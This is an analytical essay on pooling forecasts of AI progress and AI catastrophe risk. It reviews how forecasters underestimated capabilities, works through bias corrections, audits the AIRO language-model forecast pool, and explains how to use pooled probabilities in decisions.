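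Records on ordinary forecasting questions can supplement the few capability questions, but they should count for less because skill may not carry over. An analyst who counts ten ordinary questions as one capability question would treat a record of 1,000 ordinary questions as 100 capability questions. On yes-or-no questions, the learned weights would then get a 12.5% share. The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, so the analyst should publish it and check whether another ratio would noticeably change the pooled forecast.

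N is zero for forecasts of catastrophe, so the pool has to rely on family votes or on weights that the analyst sets by judgement and explains.

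## When every family errs in the same direction

A weighted average of forecasts cannot remove a bias that they all share, and forecasts of AI progress have come close to sharing one in recent years. Superforecasters, specialists, trend models and language models have mostly predicted that AI would gain abilities later than it did.

### The record since 2022

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes.

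| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Any average of the two groups' forecasts for the Olympiad lies between 2.3% and 8.6%. The groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. Pooling generally helped, and the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of trends.

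Respondents to a later survey were much more optimistic about AI. The website AI Digest questioned 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
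| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Timing contributed a lot to the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast. OpenAI announced o3, with a score of about 24%, while the survey was open. That score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

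Two of the largest misses came partly from the survey's background material. The material listed the best Cybench score as 35%, because AI Digest did not know that a US government test had measured 45%. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same rise in log-odds, their median would have been 71%, which would have nearly halved the miss. The material also listed revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there would have produced a forecast of $22 billion. Adding respondents could not have corrected either figure, since all received the same material.

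Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. In 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI systems' 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

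The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven that year. OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* describes the dispute over credit that followed. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

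At least one forecast on this subject has not yet failed. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, but the question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

#### Language models and scientific advances

Language models also tend to predict dates that are too late. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built the CUSP test from 4,760 advances in eight scientific disciplines between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models about advances that became public after each model's training data ended. On average, the predicted dates were late by anywhere from 5 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 36 months for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 9.5 months. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance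 would happen by a given date, all six performed close to chance, and always answering "no" would have been more accurate.

Part of the lateness arises because the test covers only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its test covers about seven months. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next five years. The best guess is 30 months, but for advances that arrive in the first seven months, that guess will be about 26 months late on average, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

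Selection cannot explain the gap between GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, whose training data ended only two months apart. But because of selection, an analyst shouldn't subtract 9.5 months from GPT-5.4's forecasts of hacking ability. When Wu and colleagues gave the models more of the scientific knowledge available before the cutoff, their forecasts improved but remained poor.

### Misses on dangerous capabilities

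Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have erred in the same direction as forecasts of mathematics and programming. The table adds one new case to three from earlier sections.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity specialists and generalist forecasters (median) | Models match top virologists on laboratory troubleshooting after 2030 | By April 2025 |
| AI Digest respondents (median) | 30% chance that OpenAI's risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats rises to "high" in 2025 | It rose |
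| Pimpale and colleagues' trend model | 90% on Cybench in December 2026 | About April 2026 |
| AISI's hacking trend | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success in August 2027 | April 2026 |

The second row depends on how the question was scored. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected the question to have no clear answer. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed able to give people with basic training meaningful help to create such a threat. Many respondents had doubted that models could do this. The same respondents did better on two other risk levels, giving a 60% probability to a rise in cybersecurity and 65% to a rise in autonomy, and both rose.

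The last two rows have the same cause, since Claude Mythos Preview settled both. Epoch AI measured the model's seven-month lead against a trend in exploit-writing ability that began in early 2025, so the trend already reflected the recent fast pace. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months for that lead and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5's three-month lead, so neither includes zero. But Epoch AI chose to examine Mythos Preview because it had attracted so much attention, and a model that stands out will usually be further ahead of the trend than the next one.

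Forecasters may not have made a comparable error about AI's ability to find flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A forecaster who predicted steady progress in both finding and exploiting flaws could have been right about finding them but seven months late on exploiting them.

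### Errors in the other direction

Company leaders were the main exception in Todd's review. Their forecasts of AI progress were slightly too early, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was also too early on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At those rates, something the scenario places a year away takes 16 to 18 months.

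But the direction of a forecaster's error depends on the question. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual revenue at about $65 billion, so even this fast scenario underestimated revenue. Company leaders, by contrast, expected AI to affect jobs sooner than it has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by now, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Most other forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment so far.

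Benchmark trends can also overestimate how well AI does practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that extending METR's trend greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. A trend model can therefore predict success on a hacking benchmark too late and successful attacks on defended companies too early. Pooling forecasts can reduce these errors only if the forecasters err in opposite directions on the same question.

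### A faulty method or one large miss

Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for the underestimates. The first is that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly for AI. If capabilities grow by a steady multiple each year, past frequencies will always be too low, and reasoning from the causes of progress may do better. The second is that all AI capabilities rise together, so one large mistake about the general pace affected every question.

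Todd's account of his own errors supports the second explanation. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasting the midpoint is sensible if the two trends are equally likely, but it will be too low on every question if the faster trend continues.

Older evidence also suggests that the bias isn't permanent. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined a survey of 352 AI scientists from about six years before ChatGPT and judged their forecasts of 32 milestones "just right" overall. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

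The strongest evidence for a faulty method is that forecasters kept predicting too little progress after they knew about earlier misses. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that in an early round of commissioned forecasts, progress fell at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. The 2022 tournament, the 2025 expert panel and the summer 2026 forecasts on the Millennium Problems were also too low.

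The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the misses were independent. Suppose a forecaster with a faulty method predicts progress that is too slow on 90% of questions, and one with a sound method does so on 50%. Each independent miss of this kind then multiplies the odds that the method is faulty by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The table shows what an analyst who starts from even odds should conclude from twelve questions on which progress was faster than forecast.

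| How the analyst counts the twelve questions | Factor in favour of a faulty method | Probability of a faulty method |
|---|---|---|
| One shared miss | 1.8 | 64% |
| Three separate episodes | 5.8 | 85% |
| Twelve independent misses | 1,157 | 99.9% |

Three episodes is a more reasonable count than one or twelve, because forecasters had time to learn from the surprises of 2022 and 2023 before they faced those of 2025 and 2026. Even so, 85% is probably too high, because people who write about forecasting failures go looking for them, and the record also contains some good forecasts, such as AI Digest's for RE-Bench.

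Whichever explanation is right, an analyst should start from what AI can do today, but the pace to expect from here depends on the explanation. If forecasters made one mistake about the pace and have since corrected it, their next forecasts need no adjustment, but if their method is at fault, they will underestimate the pace again.

### Adding a different kind of forecaster

The most direct remedy is to add a family that errs the other way and give each family one vote, so that several panels that predict late dates do not outweigh it. Company leaders' forecasts are harder to use because the leaders have a financial interest in how fast people think AI is moving, and few of their remarks specify a test or a deadline. A scenario such as AI 2027 is easier to use because it gives numbers and dates. The analyst should choose the family for its method, before seeing its forecasts, to avoid adding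 a forecaster just because it moves the pool in the preferred direction.

Changing a language model's prompt is not a substitute for adding a model from another family. Astral Codex Ten asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether a model could forecast as if it agreed with people who expect very fast progress. They said the model raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

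A trend model offers a different method, but its forecast may depend on a single choice. Todd notes that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, which suggests extending scores on the log-odds scale. At the end of 2025, an analyst could have drawn a line through that year's FrontierMath score of 40.7% and the score from a year earlier. The line reaches 88% at the beginning of September 2026 if it starts from the 2% that released models had achieved in late 2024, but only 54% if it starts from o3's announced 24%. The actual score was 94%, so both forecasts were too low, though the first was much closer than the panel's.

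### Correcting for past errors

An analyst can also measure the bias in past forecasts and subtract it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus tournaments and related research, describes this kind of recalibration as worthwhile on ordinary questions. The 2022 tournament's four AI outcomes illustrate how it would work here, but they are too few to establish much.

We treat each probability in the tournament table as the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so their log-odds would average zero. The superforecasters' log-odds were −2.28, −2.56, −1.38 and −3.75, which average −2.49.

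The full correction therefore adds 2.49 to the log-odds of each new forecast, which multiplies the odds by 12. If superforecasters give a 5% chance that AI will gain some dangerous capability by next year, the corrected forecast is 39%. Correcting for the specialists' average of −1.26 instead would give 16%.

These corrections are extremely uncertain. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's log-odds vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 1.81. If the four outcomes are independent, the average has a standard error of half that, and the 95% interval for the corrected forecast runs from 10% to 79%. If the outcomes amount to a single observation, the interval runs from 2% to 96%.

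A more cautious analyst would apply only part of the correction. Suppose that before looking at the record, the analyst thinks a bias is equally likely in either direction and gives its size a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The share of the measured correction to apply is then

1 / (1 + (standard error)²).

| Error correlation between the four outcomes | Effective number | Share applied | 5% becomes | 95% interval |
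|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 55% | 17% | 5% to 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 33% | 11% | 2% to 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 9% | 2% to 34% |

A correction to roughly 10% is defensible on this evidence, but a correction to 39% is defensible only if the analyst has other reasons to expect a large bias.

The correction must also be learned from the right kind of question. On the technology questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, models and people both overestimated the chance of "yes". A correction learned from those questions would lower forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which have usually been too low already.

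An analyst also should not apply this correction directly to forecasts of harm. In the earlier biorisk figures, the yearly risk is 1.5% if models have certain abilities and 0.3% if they don't. With a 5% chance of the abilities, the total risk is 0.36%. Correcting the 5% to 11% raises the total to 0.43%, but applying the same shift in log-odds to the total itself would raise it to 0.81%. The record contains evidence of bias in forecasts of capabilities, but no evidence about how dangerous those capabilities are. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

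Forecasters may have corrected some of the bias themselves. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. A correction based on forecasts from 2022 could therefore overshoot. But the 5% forecast for the Millennium Problems came after the panel's update, so the bias had probably not disappeared.

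### Widening the range

The last remedy is to keep the central forecast and widen the uncertainty around it. AISI's trend implied that models would cross the eight-hour threshold 23 months after September 2025, but Mythos Preview crossed it after about seven. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, a 95% range that includes seven months must run from 7 to 76 months, or from April 2026 to January 2032.

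A range that wide is little use for planning, and it helps with only some deadlines. It raises the chance of a crossing by the end of 2026 from 8% to 24%, but lowers the chance by the end of 2027 from 70% to 60%, because it includes both long delays and early arrivals.

If past forecasts have mostly been late, the centre of the forecast should move too. Moving it seven months earlier, which is Mythos Preview's estimated lead on Epoch AI's scale, and keeping the wide range gives a 46% chance by the end of 2026 and 81% by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's interval for that lead runs from 3 to 13 months, which puts the chance by the end of 2026 between 32% and 75%. Nobody could have made this particular adjustment in advance, because the seven months come from the model that crossed the threshold. For the next threshold, an analyst who refits the trend with Mythos Preview included should make a smaller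 adjustment, because the new trend already reflects part of that lead.

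## Checking and using a published pooled forecast

Most people who use a pooled forecast did not build it, so they have to decide how far to trust it and how to act on it. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched on 11 September 2026, is a useful case to audit because its published figures are detailed enough for readers to recalculate part of the result.

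### What AIRO publishes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system that pools forecasts from four language models every week. It uses the highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that merges many benchmarks, with only one model allowed per family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources. The pooled forecast is the unweighted median of the four.

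The table compares AIRO's forecasts of 10 September with those of the institute's expert panel from May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Deadline | AI-caused, AIRO | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
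| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting the AI-caused risk from the total shows where the models and the experts disagree. For catastrophes by 2050 that AI does not cause, the models' figures imply about 2.5% and the experts' about 2.2%. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about AI. (Subtracting medians makes this approximate.)

AIRO also forecasts the chance that AI enables someone or something to disempower humanity, and the cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents, in which AI systems act against people's intentions. Each level of harm can be reached through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. The epidemic forecasts therefore can't be compared directly with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey, which set its threshold in deaths alone. An epidemic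 that killed 20,000 people and cost $250 billion would reach that level in AIRO but fall below the survey's threshold.

The conditional forecasts link risk to capability. The models' median forecast for the highest ECI score on 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model instead assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose. The increase for the pool was a factor of 1.42, which would take the 0.47% to about 0.67%. The launch white paper adds preliminary forecasts conditional on various policies.

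### Counting the families and removing one

AIRO contains four families by the institute's definition, but two if grouped by developer. With the correlations used earlier (0.9 within a family and 0.6 between families), two models from each of two developers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. Choosing models by benchmark score probably does not help, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

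The next check is whether the answer depends on one family or on the pooling rule. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the launch announcement gives the lowest forecast, 1.5% from Opus 5, and the highest, 7.5% from GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four forecasts is 6%. This is the average of the middle two, so the forecasts from GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5.1 must add up to 12%. All four then add up to 21%, which gives a mean of 5.25%. Neither middle forecast can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%.

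These limits are tight enough to calculate several other pools.

| Pool | AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Median of the four models, as published | 6% |
| Mean of the four models | 5.25% |
| Log-odds pool of the four models | 4.5% |
| OpenAI's models only | 6% to 7.5% |
| Anthropic's models only | 3% to 4.5% |
| Mean with one vote each for OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the expert panel | 4.2% |

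The forecast ranges from 4.5% to 6% depending on the pooling rule. Removing a developer can change it more, since it could fall to 3% without OpenAI or rise to 7.5% without Anthropic. In all these cases it stays above the experts' 2% and far below Amodei's much vaguer 25%.

The figures also give some reason to doubt that models should be grouped into families by developer. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, both from Anthropic, gave forecasts at least three percentage points apart, while the forecasts from OpenAI's two models differ by at most three. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models make independent errors. If the true risk were 15%, both of their forecasts would be too low, and a single question cannot show how often their errors go in the same direction.

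Removing families one at a time cannot reveal an error they all share. AIRO has no trend model and no human forecaster in its pool, and both people and language models have underestimated AI progress in recent years. The last row of the table partly addresses this by adding a family that uses a different method. However, the experts answered a similar question, not the same one, and did so several months earlier.

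### Checking for shared sources

The models choose their own searches, but they may all find the same few pages because few sources give a probability of AI catastrophe. The best known include the institute's own surveys. Unless the system blocks it, a model could also find last week's AIRO forecast and use it as evidence for this week's. The pool would then look stable partly because its earlier forecasts were influencing its later ones.

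The lists of key sources allow a first check for overlap between models. If two models each list ten sources and have six in common, they list 14 different sources between them and share 43% of those. The lists do not include everything a model read, so low overlap is weaker evidence than high overlap. A better test is to block the most common sources, run the models again and see how far the forecasts move. At launch the models' median for 2050 was three times the experts', so the models as a group had not simply copied the experts' figure, though they could still have started from it and adjusted upwards.

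### Checking that the numbers fit together

Forecasts for different deadlines imply a risk for each period between them. AIRO's 0.01% for the first 12 months leaves 0.46% for the remaining 3.3 years to the end of 2030, or about 0.14% a year. The same calculation gives about 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.14% a year from 2051 to 2100.

The yearly risk thus rises fourteenfold after the first year, doubles again after 2030 and halves after 2050. A forecaster could believe this, for example by expecting capabilities to grow quickly and defences to catch up later. If so, the models' rationales should mention it. If they don't, the models may merely have attached very small numbers to short deadlines. (The medians at different deadlines can also come from different models, so this check works best on one model at a time.)

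The conditional forecasts allow a similar check. If the factor of 1.42 applies on average to ECI scores above a model's median, the average factor for scores below it must be 0.58, because each half has a 50% chance and the two factors must average to 1. An overall risk of 0.47% would then be the average of 0.67% with fast progress and 0.27% with slow progress. If the model instead forecasts 0.45% with slow progress, its forecasts are inconsistent.

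Even consistent conditional forecasts deserve less trust than ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI systems had improved since, but were still behind the top superforecasters.

Forecasts conditional on a policy are also easy to misread as forecasts of the policy's effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Without a licensing law, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if AI is dangerous and 1% if it is fairly safe, and the law would cut either risk by 40%. Governments have an 80% chance of passing the law if AI is dangerous, because there will be warning signs, and a 20% chance if it is fairly safe. The correct conditional forecasts are

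with the law: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 4.9%

without the law: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

The law reduces the risk in both cases, even though it appears to make catastrophe more likely. To estimate its effect, a forecaster has to hold the danger constant and compare 10% with 6%, or 1% with 0.6%. Researchers can rarely check such estimates against real events, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

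#### Changes from week to week

A weekly forecast can change without any news. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times on 23 September, put AIRO's forecast for 2050 at less than 5%, down from 6% at launch. The total of the two middle forecasts must therefore have fallen from 12% to less than 10%. A single model could have caused this by changing its answer from 6% to just under 4%, and a model may vary that much when it answers the same question twice. Running every model several times on the same day would show how large a change has to be to exceed this variation.

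A new model can enter the top four at any time, which may also change the pooled forecast. If the middle two forecasts were 5% and 7%, replacing Opus 5 with a model that forecast 7% would raise the median from 6% to 7%. When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they calculate the index with both baskets for one period. AIRO's readers similarly need a week in which both the old and the new set of models make forecasts.

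### Accuracy on comparable questions

The institute's case for trusting AIRO begins with a result the institute reported in July 2026, that AI systems tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench. That result may not apply fully to AIRO's models. The most accurate AI forecasters are usually specialised systems built by forecasting companies, and Astral Codex Ten puts general-purpose models about six months behind them.

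The larger problem is that ForecastBench includes questions a forecaster can answer well from the frequency of past events, and no such frequency exists for AI catastrophes. Epoch AI describes two kinds of question, one taken from prediction markets and the other generated automatically from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. Bastani and colleagues give the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later, which a forecaster can answer well by checking how often such records fall.

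Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly objects that the questions resolved so far tend to have short deadlines and plentiful data, while the longer-range ones are still open. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench is good evidence that language models can research a question and turn what they find into a sensible probability, but it does little to show that 6% is a better estimate than 2% for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050.

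### The argument that such numbers should not guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. They republished the essay in 2026 because they thought the estimates had become no more rigorous. They object specifically to using probabilities of human extinction from AI in public policy. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

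Their argument starts from what a government owes its citizens. Unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race, a government that restricts the release of open AI models because of a probability has to be able to justify that probability to the people who lose the benefits of those models.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to use the frequency of similar events. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which past drivers they count as similar. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroid impacts because asteroids obey known physical laws, but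 no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, and people may treat a guess as a measurement because it comes with a number.

AIRO's main forecast is about the death of a tenth of humanity, not extinction. This makes little difference to the argument, since no AI catastrophe of that size has happened either. Pooling four guesses does not answer the argument, because their average is also a guess.

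#### Scoring the smaller harms

One reply is that AIRO also forecasts much smaller disasters. Harford notes that these start at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and that people can observe losses of this size, which may provide evidence about larger ones.

Smaller harms are useful for checking forecasts because they are more common. Suppose one forecaster consistently gives some kind of event three times the probability that another does, and one of them is right. The table shows roughly how many independent questions are needed for the outcomes to favour the right forecaster by 20 to 1.

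| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,300 to 3,300 |
| 2% | 6% | 110 to 160 |
| 20% | 60% | 8 to 9 |

A threshold that AI incidents cross fairly often could therefore separate good forecasters from bad ones within a few years. Backtesting could shorten the wait. Some forecasting companies give their systems a snapshot of old data and have them forecast events that have since happened, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An analyst could backtest AIRO's method on past cyber losses, using only models whose training data ended before the losses occurred.

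A good record of forecasting small harms would still leave much of the uncertainty about catastrophe. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill about 8,000 times as many people as an event that killed 100,000. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event a tenth as likely, the catastrophe is about 8,000 times less likely than the smaller event. If each tenfold increase makes an event about a third as likely, the catastrophe is only about 90 times less likely. Two forecasters who made these different assumptions could both be accurate about events that kill thousands and differ almost ninetyfold on the probability of the catastrophe.

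The Forecasting Research Institute's work with people who disagreed about AI risk supports the same conclusion. Events observable by 2030 explained little of the participants' disagreement about 2100. One of the best indicators the institute found was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Scoring forecasts of small harms therefore answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection for cyberattacks and other recurring incidents. For catastrophes, scoring identifies forecasters who do badly on the closest questions anyone can check, which is useful but does not validate the 6% estimate.

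#### Giving reasons

Another reply is that forecasters can supply the explanation. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* argues that public forecasts need reasoning good enough to persuade even people with a lot staked on the opposite view. AIRO's rationales and source lists partly do this, but a list of reasons for concern may be as consistent with a 2% risk as with a 6% risk. To justify the number, a model would have to break the risk into parts that a reader can dispute separately, such as the chance that AI gains a capability, the chance that someone then uses it and the chance that defences fail.

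### Deciding with a pooled forecast

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* points out that every decision contains an implicit forecast. This is true even when the decision-maker refuses to use a probability. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent an attack that would do $50 billion in damage. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of the attack is above 1/50, or 2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

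This break-even probability determines whether the disagreement between families matters. The four AIRO models' forecasts of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 run from 1.5% to 7.5%. A measure that breaks even at 1% is worth taking under all four forecasts, and one that breaks even at 10% is worth taking under none, so the pooling method doesn't affect either decision. If the break-even point is 5%, the published median is above it, the mean is barely above it and the log-odds pool is below it. These differences are too small to base a policy on.

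#### Why expected loss follows the mean

Now suppose that three families forecast the $50 billion attack and disagree widely.

| Forecast | Probability of the attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.5% | $0.25 billion |
| Family B | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| Family C | 20% | $10 billion |
| Median | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| Mean | 7.2% | $3.6 billion |

If each family is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is the average of $0.25 billion, $0.5 billion and $10 billion, which is $3.6 billion. Multiplying the mean probability by $50 billion gives the same answer, because each family's expected loss is its probability times $50 billion. The $1 billion measure is therefore worth buying, but a government that saw only the median would expect to lose $0.5 billion and would reject the measure.

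The median would be the same whether Family C forecast 2% or 90%, so it can completely hide one family's high forecast. AIRO's published median would also have stayed at 6% if GPT-6 Astra had forecast 60% for 2050 instead of 7.5%, while the mean would have risen from 5.25% to 18.4%. In the actual launch figures, the median hides an unusually low forecast, Opus 5's 1.5%, which pulls the mean below the median.

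The obvious objection to the mean is that one badly calibrated family can control the decision. The analyst can test this by finding the weight on Family C below which the measure stops being worthwhile. That threshold is 6.5% if A and B share the remaining weight equally, so anyone who rejects the measure must think C has less than about a one-in-fifteen chance of being right. That may be reasonable if C has a poor record or misread the question, but they should have to argue for it, and using the median discounts C's forecast without requiring that argument.

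Giving each model family an equal chance of being right is also an assumption. If the families' forecasts are noisy readings of the same evidence, a log-odds pool may estimate the probability better, and the analyst should multiply that estimate by the loss instead. In this example the log-odds pool gives 2.3%, which is still just high enough to justify the measure.

The families' damage forecasts may differ as well. Suppose A forecasts $20 billion in damage if the attack happens, B $30 billion and C $100 billion. The average is still $50 billion, so multiplying the average probability by the average damage again gives $3.6 billion. But the families' expected losses are $0.1 billion, $0.3 billion and $20 billion, which average $6.8 billion. The analyst has to multiply within each family before averaging, or the result will be too low whenever the families that give an attack a higher probability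 also forecast more damage from it.

#### What to report beside the pool

Publishers of a pooled forecast should therefore also report each model family's forecast. For AIRO's 2050 forecast, a useful entry would be: "Median 6%, mean 5.25%; individual models 1.5% to 7.5%; OpenAI's models 6% to 7.5%, Anthropic's 3% to 4.5%; expert panel 2%." The publishers have the individual forecasts, so they could replace the two developer ranges with single figures. They should also give the date, the exact models and the number of runs.

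Readers should not treat the range from 1.5% to 7.5% as a confidence interval, because the four models may share a bias.

Publishers should also explain which forecasts overlap. AIRO's separate forecasts for epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment are more useful than its main figure for deciding between, say, better screening of DNA orders and better network defences. But one event could count under several headings, so adding the probabilities would count it more than once. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the study of 272 experts includes the same warning about its 24 risks. The experts put 18 of those risks above 10%. At exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85% if the risks were independent, and 10% if they all came from a single scenario.
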